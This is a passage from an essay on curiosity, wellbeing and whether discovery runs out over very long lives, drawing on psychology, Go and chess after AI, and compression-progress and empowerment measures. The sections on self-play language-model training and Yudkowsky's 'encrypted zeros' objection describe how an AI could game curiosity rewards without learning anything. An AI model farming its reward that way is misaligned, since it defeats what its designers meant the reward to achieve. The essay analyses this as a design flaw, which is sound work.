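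The decline in curiosity is harder to interpret. It could come from an ageing brain, from having less time left, or from having seen so much already. Only the last would trouble someone who never aged, but in ordinary lives all three happen together.

### A future that doesn't shrink

Carstensen's own explanation, socioemotional selectivity theory, is that people's goals depend on how much time they think they have left. People who expect a long future explore, because new knowledge and acquaintances may be useful later. As their future shortens, they turn to what is rewarding now, which usually means the people they already love.

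Suppose seeing an old friend every week is worth 5 points a year, while getting to know a stranger is worth 2 points in the first year and 6 in every year after that. Over T years, the friend adds 5T points and the stranger adds 6T − 4, so the stranger is the better choice only for someone with more than four years left.

Helene Fung, Carstensen and Amy Lutz tested the idea in 1999 by asking people whether they would rather spend a free half hour with a close relative, the writer of a book they had just read, or an acquaintance they seemed to have a lot in common with. Older people mostly chose the relative, and younger people had no such clear preference. But when the researchers asked older people to imagine that a medical advance had just given them 20 more years in reasonable health, the preference disappeared. In Hong Kong, young people also favoured familiar company shortly before the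 handover to China in 1997, and the difference between age groups returned a year later.

If someone never aged, her time ahead would not shrink, so the theory predicts that age would never cause her to make this turn. At 1,000 she would have as much reason to meet strangers as she had at 25, which is encouraging for anyone who fears losing their curiosity. But if older people are content because they have stopped investing in the future, she might never reach that contentment.

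Some evidence contradicts this gloomier prediction. Daniel Grühn, Neika Sharifian and Qiao Chu found in 2016 that people who felt their time was short tended to report worse wellbeing, which is odd if a short future makes older people content. Older people may instead be content because they have learned to avoid quarrels and unpleasant people, a skill that a healthy person of 500 could still use. Carstensen's theory explains whose company people choose better than it explains their moods. It also applies to endings other than death, such as leaving a city or finishing a degree, and a very long life would contain plenty of those.

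### Coming into money

In 1978 Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman compared 22 winners of the Illinois State Lottery with 22 people from the same areas. The winners weren't significantly happier, and they took less pleasure in ordinary things such as eating breakfast. Psychologists have cited the study ever since as evidence that the happiness from good fortune fades.

Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, had far better evidence. They surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw, without mentioning lotteries in the invitation. They compared people only within groups where chance alone had decided who won how much, and they published their analysis plan before seeing any answers.

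Each $100,000 in winnings raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. If the effect grew in proportion, a million dollars would add about 0.7 points. The effect showed no sign of fading, and was 0.058 standard deviations among players who had won at least eleven years earlier. The effects on happiness (0.016) and mental health (0.013) were smaller, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

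The new study contradicts the old one less than it seems to. When Lindqvist and colleagues rescaled Brickman's result, they got an effect on happiness of 0.014 per $100,000, almost the same as their own. Brickman's sample was too small to establish much. His winners received an average of about $1.2 million in 2011 dollars, and given the margin of error, they could have been anywhere from 0.4 standard deviations less happy than their neighbours to 0.7 happier.

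The money lastingly improved how the winners judged their lives, mainly because they were more satisfied with their finances, but it had little detectable effect on how they felt. A hedonist should therefore see little evidence that it made their lives better, while a desire theorist can see more, since the winners presumably had more of what they wanted.

Most winners also kept working and cut their hours only modestly, so we can learn a good deal from them about having money but very little about having nothing to do. Some of their satisfaction may also have come from being richer than the people around them. In a post-instrumental condition, everyone might be rich, and that source of satisfaction could disappear.

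### More free hours

*Having Too Little or Too Much Time* (Sharif, Mogilner and Hershfield, 2021) compares free time with life satisfaction, using diaries in which 21,736 Americans recorded their previous 24 hours. The researchers counted an activity as free time if at least 90 per cent of a separate group called it discretionary, as with watching television or seeing friends. The diarists had also rated their lives from 0 to 10. These ratings rose with free time up to about two hours a day, stayed roughly level between two and five hours, and fell after that.

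Beyond about three and a half hours of free time a day, each extra hour went with a rating only 0.041 points lower. At that rate, a person with sixteen free hours would give a rating about half a point lower than someone with three and a half, roughly the difference between married and unmarried people in the same data. Free time explained only about 0.3 per cent of the variation in people's ratings. But a one-day diary is a poor guide to how much free time someone usually has, so the true link could be stronger.

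Causation could also run the other way, because a depressed person may drop her obligations and end up with long empty days. The pattern remained when Sharif and colleagues left out the unemployed, and again when they left out everyone over 66. But more hours spent with other people went with slightly higher ratings, and ratings didn't fall with more hours spent on things most people consider productive, such as hobbies and exercise.

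To test for causation, they asked 2,565 people to imagine having 15 minutes, three and a half hours or seven hours of free time a day for at least six months. People expected their wellbeing to be 5.5, 6.0 and 5.9 out of 7, respectively. The drop from three and a half hours to seven was only a tenth of a point, which could be due to chance. In a second experiment, people expected to feel clearly worse with seven hours than with three and a half if they imagined wasting the time, and slightly better if they imagined using it productively. But the instructions described productive time as useful and fulfilling and unproductive time as neither, which nearly told people how to answer. People in both experiments were also only predicting how they would feel, since nobody received the free time.

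### Losing a job and leaving one

Unemployed and retired people both have plenty of free time, but their lives go very differently. In a large German survey, people who lost their jobs were still less satisfied years later, and Diener and colleagues note that the effect seems to last even after people find work again. Lost income explains only part of this. Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann followed German men through the 1980s and estimated in 1998 that the other effects of unemployment did much more harm than the lost income.

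In 2014, Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb isolated one of the harms of unemployment by studying long-term unemployed Germans who reached retirement. Retiring hardly changed their days and brought no extra money or new colleagues, but nobody expected them to have a job any more. Their life satisfaction rose, while people who retired from a job showed little change on average. Much of the misery of unemployment therefore seems to come from failing to be what a person of working age is supposed to be.

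Knabe, Schöb and two colleagues had similarly found in 2010 that the unemployed people they interviewed were much less satisfied with their lives than people with jobs, but felt about as good over the course of a day. They enjoyed most activities less than employed people did, though not having to spend the day at work made up for it.

Besides standing, work can make a life better. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, giving some of them paid work and others the same amount of money without work. The paid work improved wellbeing substantially more than the money alone, and 66 per cent of the workers were willing to give up cash payments to keep working for a while without pay.

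| What changes | Income | Standing | Company and purpose | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A German loses her job | Falls | Falls | Mostly lost | Falls for years |
| A long-term unemployed German retires | Little change | Recovers | Still missing | Rises |
| A German retires from a job | Falls somewhat | Kept | Partly lost | Little change |
| A refugee gets money | Rises | Little change | Still missing | Rises less than with work |
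| A refugee gets work at the same pay | Rises | May rise | Gained | Rises more |

Being out of work would hardly be shameful if nobody had a job. Andrew Clark found in 2003 that unemployment hurt British people less when more of those around them were out of work too. But people fared badly in the best-known case of a whole community losing its work, the Austrian village of Marienthal, which Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied in the early 1930s after its textile mill closed. The villagers had far more free time and did less with it. Loans from the village library fell by about half, although borrowing had become free, and men who had once been active in politics stood about in the street. Jahoda later argued that a job gives people a timetable, company outside the family, a shared purpose and a place in society, as well as a wage.

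The villagers were also poor and often hungry, unlike the people in Bostrom's solved world, and they didn't know when their situation would end. Comfortable retirement is probably a better guide, but a pensioner can look back on forty years of being useful and has friends and habits that work helped to form. Someone born after machines had taken over the work would have to get her daily routine, her company and her sense of having earned her place from something else.

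### What people get over

The theory behind the 1978 lottery study was the hedonic treadmill, an extreme form of hedonic adaptation. Brickman and Donald Campbell proposed in 1971 that people react to good and bad events but soon return to neutral.

Diener and colleagues keep the idea that people adapt to events, but make five revisions to it. People return to a mildly happy state rather than a neutral one. That level differs from person to person, partly because of inherited temperament. Pleasant feelings, unpleasant feelings and satisfaction can move separately. The level can also shift over time. Over 17 years, 24 per cent of a large sample of Germans ended up significantly above or below where they had started. People also differ a great deal in how they adapt to the same event.

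Marriage fits the old theory best, since the average German's satisfaction rose around the wedding and soon returned to its earlier level. But some people, more often those who had been less satisfied beforehand, stayed happier for many years, and others ended up less satisfied than before. Widows and widowers took about eight years to recover almost fully. Divorce also had a lasting effect. Disability was the worst case, as people officially certified as completely disabled were 1.2 standard deviations less satisfied than before and showed very little sign of recovery over an average of seven years.

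Machines that cured every disability would remove that loss. Bereavement would be rarer but would remain. If a woman always has ten close friends, each with a yearly risk of death of 0.0007, she will lose one about every 143 years. If each death takes her eight years to get over, she will spend about 6 per cent of her life recovering. If each death instead leaves her permanently 0.1 standard deviations less satisfied, then after ten deaths, or about 1,430 years, she will have lost a full standard deviation, almost as much as the people with complete disabilities.

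A seven-year study can't show whether a wound will take fifty years to heal or never heal. In an ordinary life the difference barely matters, but over many centuries it could determine whether someone ends up contented or worn down. The same uncertainty applies to gains. Lottery winners were still more satisfied after a decade or two, but nobody knows whether they would be after a century.

### After the machines won

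In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Within about ten years no human could compete with the best programs, but people kept playing. Chess.com, the largest chess website, reported more than 200 million registered members in 2025, twice as many as at the end of 2022. So a game can thrive for decades after people have lost any hope of being the best at it. Stronger machines didn't necessarily make chess more popular, since many of those accounts must be idle, and the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* brought in a lot of newcomers.

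Go has fared less well, at least in Japan. The annual leisure survey there counted more than ten million players in the early 1980s, but only about two million by 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one. The number has fallen further since, but AlphaGo came far too late to explain most of the decline.

Professional Go players made markedly better decisions after superhuman Go programs appeared. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a Go program to estimate the chance of winning after each human move and after the program's own choice in the same position, and rated the human's decision higher when the gap was smaller. After the superhuman programs appeared,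 players also made more moves that nobody had made before in the same position, and these new moves were more often good ones.

This apparent burst of creativity probably owed a great deal to copying. A move can be new to human Go because a player learned it from a program, and Sukwoong Choi and colleagues found that professionals improved most in the opening, where memorising a program's choices is easiest. But players probably also discovered that some moves their teachers had forbidden were sound. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs encouraged players to abandon tradition.

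Lee retired in November 2019, aged 36. He told the news agency Yonhap that even if he became number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". In later interviews he said that losing to AlphaGo had felt like the collapse of his world and that he could no longer enjoy the game. He had learned Go as an art that two people create together, and studying it now felt like consulting an answer sheet. He had other reasons to leave, including a long dispute with the Korean association of professionals, and he was past the age at which most Go players peak, but these are not grounds for dismissing what he said about the machines.

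Shin Jin-seo, Lee's successor at the top of Korean Go, studies with AI so closely that fans gave him a nickname combining his name with the Korean for artificial intelligence. He was 15 when AlphaGo beat Lee. One explanation for the difference between them is that Lee had built his life on a goal that AI put out of reach, while Shin formed his ambitions knowing that the best player would never be human. People who grow up in a post-instrumental condition might likewise mind it less than those who live through the change. Two players are too few to establish this, and Lee may just have cared about something that Shin doesn't.

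For almost everyone else, very little changed. A club player who was the millionth best in the world dropped, at worst, one place. She still had friends to play and mistakes to correct, and now had a teacher stronger than any champion. At the top of chess, some players have found computers harder to live with, because opponents can memorise twenty moves of computer analysis before a game. One response has been freestyle chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row into one of 960 arrangements so that preparation is nearly useless. Magnus Carlsen, the strongest player of his generation, helped to found a professional tour for it, which began in 2025.

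Chess and Go were always games, so they lost no practical use when machines became better at them. Spectators still pay to watch people play, and professionals still earn a living. The chess boom is therefore not evidence that a surgeon or a translator would be happy to keep working for the love of it once nobody needed their work.

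## Discovery in mathematical form

A chess player who learns from a stronger machine can keep improving as long as there is more about chess for her to learn. Over centuries, she might run out of things to learn, first in chess and then in everything else. A few writers have tried to work out mathematically whether that would happen, and researchers who build machines designed to be curious have had to define exactly what makes something worth exploring.

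### Learning uses up fun and brings more within reach

Before Peer took up carving table legs in *Permutation City*, he had spent sixty-seven years studying the brain, written more than three hundred comic operas and proved new results in group theory. Yudkowsky's *Complex Novelty* treats this as a prediction that people with very long lives would run out of better things to do. A reader replied that Peer hasn't run out of anything, because software picks his hobbies at random. But a real person could still run out of better things to do.

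Yudkowsky's main example is the Rubik's Cube. Someone solving one for the first time discovers "operators", sequences of moves that swap a few pieces and leave the rest alone. She may also discover that turning the faces can't produce some arrangements. If she takes a cube apart and puts it back together at random, it has only a one in twelve chance of being solvable. (Yudkowsky struggled for months with a childhood cube that turned out to be insoluble.) Her second cube may still be fun, but the idea of an operator is no longer new. Turning the faces of an ordinary cube can produce about 4.3 × 10^19 positions, but one method solves them all, so having many puzzles matters much less than having many different things to learn from them.

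Clever people may use up fun faster because they learn faster, but Yudkowsky thinks the new problems they become able to solve outweigh this. A chimpanzee can spend its life on tasks that would bore a person, but Yudkowsky bets that nobody could train one to solve a Rubik's Cube. A problem is fun for a mind only if it is neither trivial nor impossible for that mind, and learning changes which problems qualify. Solving the cube makes similar puzzles too easy, but it also brings group theory, the mathematics of combining such moves, within reach.

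Yudkowsky then suggests that if N is the size of a mind, the number of problems it can represent grows as 2^N, while the number that are fun might grow only as N². At N = 100, that would be 10,000 fun problems among about 1.27 × 10^30. He says that even this slow growth would provide far more fun than anyone could handle.

That depends on numbers he doesn't give. At one problem a week, 10,000 problems last 192 years. If the person could then double the size of her mind, she would have 40,000 problems in total, and the new ones would last another 575 years. N² is only an illustration, and nobody knows how the supply grows. But on these figures, she has to keep growing to stay interested. Only about one problem in 10^26 is fun, so she would never find one by choosing at random.

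### Minds that stay the same size

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A mind whose memory holds n bits can be in 2^n different states, so if it lives through more than 2^n moments, it must be in some state at least twice. If the world outside it is also unchanged and nothing happens by chance, it will then repeat the same sequence forever. In a changing world it could do something different next, but it would still have only a finite number of possible states of mind.

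This is a problem only for endless lives. At a thousand states a second, a life of 1,430 years contains about 4.5 × 10^13 states. A memory of 46 bits, slightly less than many computers use to store a six-letter word, could go through them all without a repeat. Avoiding exact repetition is therefore easy, but it is worth very little, since a counter that only added one could do it too.

Yudkowsky would let minds grow, and he doubts that there is a maximum useful size. A mind living forever without repetition would then need endless room to grow.

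### Busy Beavers

Even a growing mind might run out of deep insights and have only trivial facts left to discover, such as 845 × 109 = 92,105. Yudkowsky offers an analogy from computer science as a reason to hope otherwise.

A Turing machine is a simple imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a small table of rules. Its number of "states" measures how big the table is. Some machines eventually stop and others run for ever. The Busy Beaver number for N is the most steps that any N-state machine with two symbols takes before stopping, starting from a blank tape. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. Yudkowsky gave the fifth as "believed to be 47,176,870". Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues have since proved this in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025), with a computer checking every step of the proof.

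No program can calculate these numbers for every N. If one could, we could use it to tell whether any given machine ever stops, because a machine still running after the Busy Beaver number of steps must run for ever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can settle this for all machines. Yudkowsky suggests that larger machines must therefore keep behaving in new ways that no earlier insight or finite summary can cover, so a learner with infinite time could find an endless series of deep lessons in them. He calls this argument suggestive but not conclusive.

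The proof of the fifth value allows a small test of the analogy. It covers 181,385,789 machines, and 96.7 per cent of them either stop early or fall into simple loops. A second general method settles all but 6,837 of the rest. Only 13 machines, about one in 14 million, need individual proofs. One of these runs for more than 10^51 steps before it settles into a loop, and another keeps two counts in Fibonacci numbers. So there are surprises, as Yudkowsky expected, but almost all of the machines are routine.

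The six-state machines are much harder. Whether some of them halt depends on unsolved problems in number theory, and Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the sixth value. They are partly joking, since an expert made the same prediction about the fifth in 1990.

The analogy is weakest as an argument about enjoyment. Turing's result means that no single method answers every question of this kind, but some answers may contain no lesson a person could understand. A machine might run for an enormous time without any reason short enough to explain. Yudkowsky expects readers to say that studying slightly larger Turing machines until the end of time doesn't sound exciting, but some people like it. The online group that settled the fifth value exchanged about 135,000 messages, and most of its contributors had no academic post.

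### Endless truths that nobody cares about

There are infinitely many multiplication facts, but a child who can do long multiplication has already learned most of what there is to learn from them. So there could be infinitely many truths to discover but only a few interesting ones.

In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) argue that the mathematics people value is a tiny part of all valid mathematics, and that it stands out because definitions and theorems can shorten it. In the simplest example, writing a million takes a million tally strokes but only seven digits in decimal notation. Similarly, a mathematician can write "prime" instead of spelling out its definition, and can use the word to define something else.

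They tested this on MathLib, a library of hundreds of thousands of definitions and theorems in Lean. An entry's length hardly depends on how many layers of earlier definitions it rests on. But if every term were replaced with its definition until only basic symbols remained, the length would roughly double with each layer, and the longest entry would reach about 10^104 symbols. In their models, definitions can shorten expressions this much when the number of expressions grows slowly with length, such as with the square of the length, but mostly can't when it grows exponentially. They conclude that the number of valued mathematical expressions grows at the slower rate, while the total number grows exponentially, as Yudkowsky guessed.

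*Flood and Harvest* (2026) finds something similar in a related model, where valuable statements make up a shrinking fraction of the total as longer statements become reachable. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) says that proofs nobody can shorten are not typical of what people understand or care about. Machines a billion times faster than people would have to avoid such proofs too.

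The models are very simple, and because people wrote MathLib, it was bound to contain mathematics that people can handle. Being easy to shorten also isn't enough to make something interesting, since 1,000,001 is about as easy to shorten as 1,000,000 and no more interesting. Still, a supply that grows like N² never runs out. If these models are roughly right, a mathematician with centuries ahead of her should worry less about a lack of good theorems than about finding them among the dull ones.

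### Counting discovery in bits

In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a way to measure how interesting something is to a particular learner. In his account, something is interesting while the learner is finding shorter ways to describe it. He wanted machines to seek out such progress, so he made it a reward, which in machine learning is a number that a system tries to increase through its choices.

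Suppose L(model, record) is the number of bits needed to describe everything the learner has observed, including the bits needed to describe the model itself. In its simplest version, the reward for a new model is

reward = L(old model, record) − L(new model, record).

Both models have to describe the same record, because otherwise the difference would partly reflect new observations.

For example, a woman records whether it rained on each of 1,000 days, using one bit a day. She then notices that it rained on only 190 of them. By giving the common dry days shorter codes than the wet ones, she can describe the same record in about 700 bits.

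| What she studies | Bits before | Bits after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weather record, when she notices that rain is rare | 1,000 | 700 | 300 |
| A screen of random noise | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| The weather record again, with no new pattern | 700 | 700 | 0 |

She gets no reward from noise, which has no pattern to find, or from familiar material, whose pattern she has already found. Schmidhuber's examples are a screen of white noise and a room that is always dark.

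He considers a thing more beautiful to someone the fewer bits she needs to describe it, but interesting to her only while that number is falling. Parfit could therefore have kept finding *Figaro* beautiful after learning all he could from it, but a listener who cared only about compression progress would have stopped going to see it.

### Why one record can't last for ever

The total reward from a fixed record has a limit. Suppose the record takes L₀ bits to describe at first, then L₁ after one improvement, L₂ after the next, and so on. Adding up the rewards gives

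(L₀ − L₁) + (L₁ − L₂) + … + (Lₙ₋₁ − Lₙ) = L₀ − Lₙ.

The total reward is the first length minus the last, because every length in between cancels out. Since the last length, Lₙ, can't be less than the shortest possible description, the total can't exceed the first length minus the shortest. If the description of the weather record shrinks from 1,000 bits to 700, then 650, then 400, the rewards are 300, 50 and 250, which add up to 600. A single drop from 1,000 to 400 would give the same total. If 400 bits is the shortest possible description, nothing remains to discover, although the learner may never know this, because no general method can find the shortest description of every record.

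Forgetting and relearning doesn't raise the total score if the formula subtracts losses. If the woman forgets her model, the description goes back up from 700 bits to 1,000, and she loses 300 points that she can then regain. If the formula counted only gains, a machine could keep scoring for ever by forgetting and relearning one fact. With losses subtracted, Greene's chess player gains nothing overall from relearning the game every 300 years, though she might reasonably object that she enjoyed it each time.

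New observations can raise the limit only if they contain patterns the learner doesn't already know, because her current model already describes familiar patterns efficiently. The reward for a discovery also grows with the length of the record. Noticing that rain is rare saves 0.3 bits for each day recorded, so it scores 300 points after 1,000 days and 3,000 after 10,000. A learner with plenty of time would therefore score higher by putting off the discovery, like Koopmans's immortal who keeps postponing her celebration, even though few people would think a discovery better for having come late. In Schmidhuber's design, the part that improves the model works separately from the part that chooses actions, so the learner could delay only by looking elsewhere.

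Memory is another limit. Schmidhuber wants learners to keep everything they observe, and estimates that half of a human brain's capacity could hold about 95 years of experience at 100,000 bits a second. Spread over 1,430 years, the same capacity would allow only about 6,600 bits a second. Someone who lived that long would have to discard most of what she observed, including parts that a later idea might have explained.

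### Robots that follow their own progress

Learning progress, the rate at which a learner's errors are falling, is a simpler measure than compression progress. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner built this measure into robots and described the results in 2007.

Their robot predicts what will happen after each action and records how wrong it was. Its learning progress is its average error some time ago minus its average error recently. Suppose it can do three things:

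| Activity | Error before | Error now | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look at a blank wall | 2% | 2% | 0 |
| Bat at a hanging toy | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| Watch random flickering | 50% | 50% | 0 |

A robot that looked for the largest prediction errors would keep watching the flicker, because it could never learn to predict it. Researchers call this the "noisy TV" problem. A robot that looked for learning progress would bat at the toy until its predictions stopped improving and then move on.

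The robot has to track its error separately for each kind of situation. If it kept only one running average, its error would fall from 50 per cent to 2 when it turned from the flicker to the wall, even though it had learned nothing. Oudeyer and colleagues therefore had the robot group its experiences as it went along and measure progress within each group.

In their best-known experiment, a robot dog lay on a baby's play mat with a toy it could bite, a toy it could bat, and another robot that answered its sounds. It moved at random at first, then concentrated on one kind of movement at a time, and eventually bit the first toy and batted the second, although nobody had programmed the order of these stages.

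For a while, such a robot can still mistake noise for progress. If it averages its errors over 25 guesses and is wrong half the time by chance, two averages will typically differ by about 14 percentage points, almost as much as its real progress with the toy. Averaging over more guesses reduces this problem but makes the robot slower to notice real improvement. The people in the monster game who spent more than a third of their guesses on random food had a similar difficulty, although they were also preparing for a test.

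### The 85 per cent rule

A learner can use learning progress to choose an activity, but not to decide how hard to make it. In 2019 Robert Wilson and colleagues calculated the best difficulty for tasks in which a learner sorts examples into two categories. Each example lies a distance d from the boundary between the categories, and the learner perceives that distance with small errors that follow a bell curve. If k is the sharpness of her perception, her chance of a wrong answer is Φ(−dk), where Φ(x) is the probability that a value drawn from a standard bell curve falls below x.

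A small increase in sharpness lowers her chance of error at the rate d × φ(dk), where φ is the height of the bell curve. The rate is low for very easy examples, where she makes few mistakes, and for very hard ones, where she is nearly guessing however sharp she is. It is highest when dk = 1, where her error rate is Φ(−1), or 15.9 per cent, so she learns fastest when she is right about 84 per cent of the time. The researchers call this the eighty-five per cent rule.

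The rule assumes that there are two categories, that errors follow a bell curve, that the learner improves in small steps that reduce her error rate, and that someone can adjust the difficulty. If large errors are more common than a bell curve implies, the best success rate can fall to 75 per cent. The rule doesn't apply to a mathematician who fails at a research problem nearly every day, because she isn't sorting examples into categories.

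The same model is less encouraging about practice over centuries, because even at the ideal difficulty, sharpness grows only with the square root of practice time. Someone who reached a certain sharpness after ten years would need 40 years in total to double it, 160 to quadruple it and 640 to reach eight times that level. She would keep improving, but perhaps too slowly to notice. The model also covers only how fast she learns, not how long she would keep practising. People played Lomas's maths game longest when it was easier and taught them more slowly.

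### Machines that set their own problems

Researchers now use similar ideas to train language models without a human teacher. In Absolute Zero (Andrew Zhao and colleagues, 2025), one model invents short programming puzzles and also tries to solve them. It earns nothing for inventing a puzzle that it always or never solves. For any other puzzle, the reward is one minus the success rate. In R-Zero (Chengsong Huang and colleagues, later that year), one copy of a model writes questions for another. The writer's reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the share of the solver's attempts that agree with its most common answer.

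| Share of attempts that succeed (Absolute Zero) or agree (R-Zero) | Absolute Zero reward | R-Zero reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 85% | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Both rewards are proxies for improvement because they measure only how difficult a problem currently is for the solver, so a question about a coin toss could earn the maximum reward in R-Zero. Absolute Zero avoids this problem by accepting only programs that give the same output every time. But such a program could output a single digit of an encrypted message, and a model that guessed that digit correctly half the time would earn 0.5 without learning anything. R-Zero also has no outside check on its answers. As its questions became harder over three rounds, the share of its majority answers that were correct fell from 79 to 63 per cent.

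Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) say in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* that maintaining a supply of material that is both new and learnable is still an open problem. Some systems use a language model to judge what a person would find interesting, but a machine may not learn from the same material as a person. OpenAI's mathematical model produced 722 manuscripts, but it worked on problems the company had given it.

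Compression progress measures only what a learner has already learned, but a learner that sets its own problems must also judge them before working on them. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore define interest as the progress a learner can expect from further effort. Under two of their three assumptions about the kinds of data the world contains, the chance of another breakthrough roughly halves with each extra bit of complexity the learner adds to its model without success, so after ten such bits it would be about a thousandth of what it was. How recently the last breakthrough came matters much more than its size. They found the same trend in experiments with three very simple kinds of computer.

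This supports moving on from a subject that has gone stale, but it doesn't settle how much remains to discover. Under the third assumption, which favours data that a computer can produce quickly, the learner should expect almost no further progress. The calculation also leaves out what the learner is studying. A mathematician may have good reasons, specific to her problem, to expect a breakthrough after twenty years without progress.

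### Encrypted zeros

Schmidhuber presented compression progress at the 2009 Singularity Summit, which The New Atlantis (2009) covered live, including his talk. As Yudkowsky later told it, Schmidhuber proposed it as the objective for an advanced machine because it would lead the machine to do science and make art. Yudkowsky objected from the audience that the machine could meet this objective much more easily by building a device that encrypted a long run of identical digits with a secret key, showed the machine the encrypted digits, and then revealed the key.

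Suppose the device encrypts a million zeros with a 128-bit key. Without the key, the machine can't find a pattern, so it needs a million bits to store the encrypted message. Once it has the key, it can store "a million zeros, encrypted with this key", which takes 128 bits plus a short description of the method. This saves more than 990,000 bits, compared with 300 for discovering that rain is rare. The device can then choose another key and start again. The limit on a fixed record doesn't prevent this, because each new message adds to the record.

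Schmidhuber's measure is meant for learners with limited computing power, and for them the trick does produce a saving. A learner with unlimited computing power would gain nothing from it, since it could try every key and find the zeros at once. Schmidhuber could also add other rewards. In his 2008 paper he treats curiosity as working alongside external goals, so the objection is much stronger against compression progress as a machine's only objective than against it as one motive among several.

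Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, accepts that some things that count as interesting by this measure don't interest people. The number of bits saved is a poor guide to an insight's depth because it depends heavily on how much data the insight covers. Noticing that the wallpaper in an hour of video repeats may save millions of bits, while Einstein's theory of gravity would save almost none in a record of falling apples, because Newton's already describes them well.

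Looks also points out that people like rewards to arrive in a way that keeps people from being satisfied too soon. A reader of a detective novel could learn the answer at once by turning to the last page. Her total reward would be the same either way, but most readers would feel that they had spoiled the book.

### Novelty for its own sake

Schmidhuber's reason for building curiosity into a machine is mainly practical. A better explanation of the past usually helps to predict the future, and a machine with limited computing power would take too long to discover this for itself. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* argues that people's interest in novelty also began as a means to an end. Evolution gave people boredom because it made them explore, just as it gave them sexual desire because it led to children, but people now want novelty and sex even when they serve no such purpose.

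He contrasts this with a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Like the woman who never tires of her favourite game, it would stop exploring once a better method became too unlikely to be worth searching for. A machine that Schmidhuber's formula rewarded would be more like a person in one respect, because it would keep looking for things to learn even when they were no longer useful.

An agent that followed the formula would differ from a person in what it counted as new. Yudkowsky wants people to seek novelty only at a middle level, between breathing and thinking. He imagines a conscious chess program that enjoys every game until it can watch its own code, and then sees only the same procedure repeating. The formula doesn't distinguish between levels, because it counts every bit saved equally. Anyone who wanted to use it as an objective for human good would still have to decide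 which bits matter, which is the hard part of the original question.

Hanson challenges even the middle level, replying that many people are happy to go on winning in the same way. He says that when such people want something new, they don't expect or want to learn anything from it. Another reader answered that these people's lives probably vary more than they seem to from a distance, and that they would find it unbearable to repeat one level of a video game forever. The museum visitors who enjoyed a second tour fit both views, because they were happy to repeat the visit but may have enjoyed it because they noticed things they had missed.

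A couple who have had breakfast together for fifty years are a harder case for any theory based on learning. Each can predict most of what the other will say, so by Schmidhuber's measure a stranger would be much better company. Schmidhuber leaves pleasures such as a hot bath on a cold day outside his theory, so he wouldn't call this a mistake in it. But the breakfasts may be a large part of why either of them wants another year. If Williams is right that each person can want only a finite number of things, an account of a good long life needs to include the things that stay good after a person has learned all they can from them.

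## Control in mathematical form, and assistants built on it

People also want some say in what happens to them, whether or not they learn anything from it. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed a measure of this called empowerment. It measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can influence what the agent later observes.

The researchers wanted a single rule that would help any animal or robot survive, not a description of a good life. They noticed that many different goals involve having more options. Money lets a person do more things, high rank gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and Othello players do better with more moves available. Their rule of thumb was "everything else being equal, keep your options open".

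### Counting what a person could bring about

Suppose a woman stands on a large open grid, and at each step she can move to one of the four neighbouring squares or stay put. She can reach 13 squares in two steps, so her two-step empowerment is log₂ 13, or about 3.70 bits. From a corner she can reach only 6, which gives 2.58 bits.

The full formula also covers actions with uncertain results:

E = max I(A; S), where I(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / p(s)].

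- A is a sequence of actions, and S is what she observes after the last of them.
- p(a) is how often she would choose the particular sequence a.
- p(s|a) is the chance that she observes s after doing a, which depends on the world and not on her choices.
- p(s) is the overall chance that she observes s, averaged over everything she might do.
- Σ adds up the results for every pair of a and s.
- I(A; S), the mutual information, is how many bits a stranger who saw only the outcome would learn, on average, about what she had done.
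- "max" means trying every possible p(a) and keeping the highest result.

On the grid, the mutual information is highest when she ends up on each of the 13 squares equally often. If she chose at random among her 25 possible pairs of moves, it would be slightly lower, at 3.54 bits, because five of the pairs leave her where she started. If she always took two steps north, it would be zero, because the stranger would learn nothing new. Her empowerment is 3.70 bits in all three cases, because it measures what she could do, whichever moves she chooses.

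Unreliable results lower the figure. A light switch that always works gives her one bit. A switch that does the opposite of what she wants 11 per cent of the time gives her half a bit, and one that does so half the time gives her none.

She also has to be able to notice the result. In five steps on the open grid she can reach 61 squares, which is 5.93 bits. If she starts near a box she can push, she may have as much as 7.79 bits, because she can also change where the box ends up. She loses the extra bits if she can't see the box.

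This measure fits several things people say about control. Yudkowsky's gardener has no empowerment over her tomatoes if they thrive whether or not she waters them, and she gains some once neglect can kill them. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) cites research in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration.

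People also seem to look for options when they explore. In 2023 Franziska Brändle and colleagues studied 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2, an online game in which players combine simple things, such as water and earth, to make new ones. Players favoured combinations likely to produce something they could use to make more things.

But empowerment can't be all that people value in control. In Schulz's retirement home study, advance notice of visits helped residents about as much as choosing the times, although it gave them no influence over the visits.

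### Helping without knowing what someone wants

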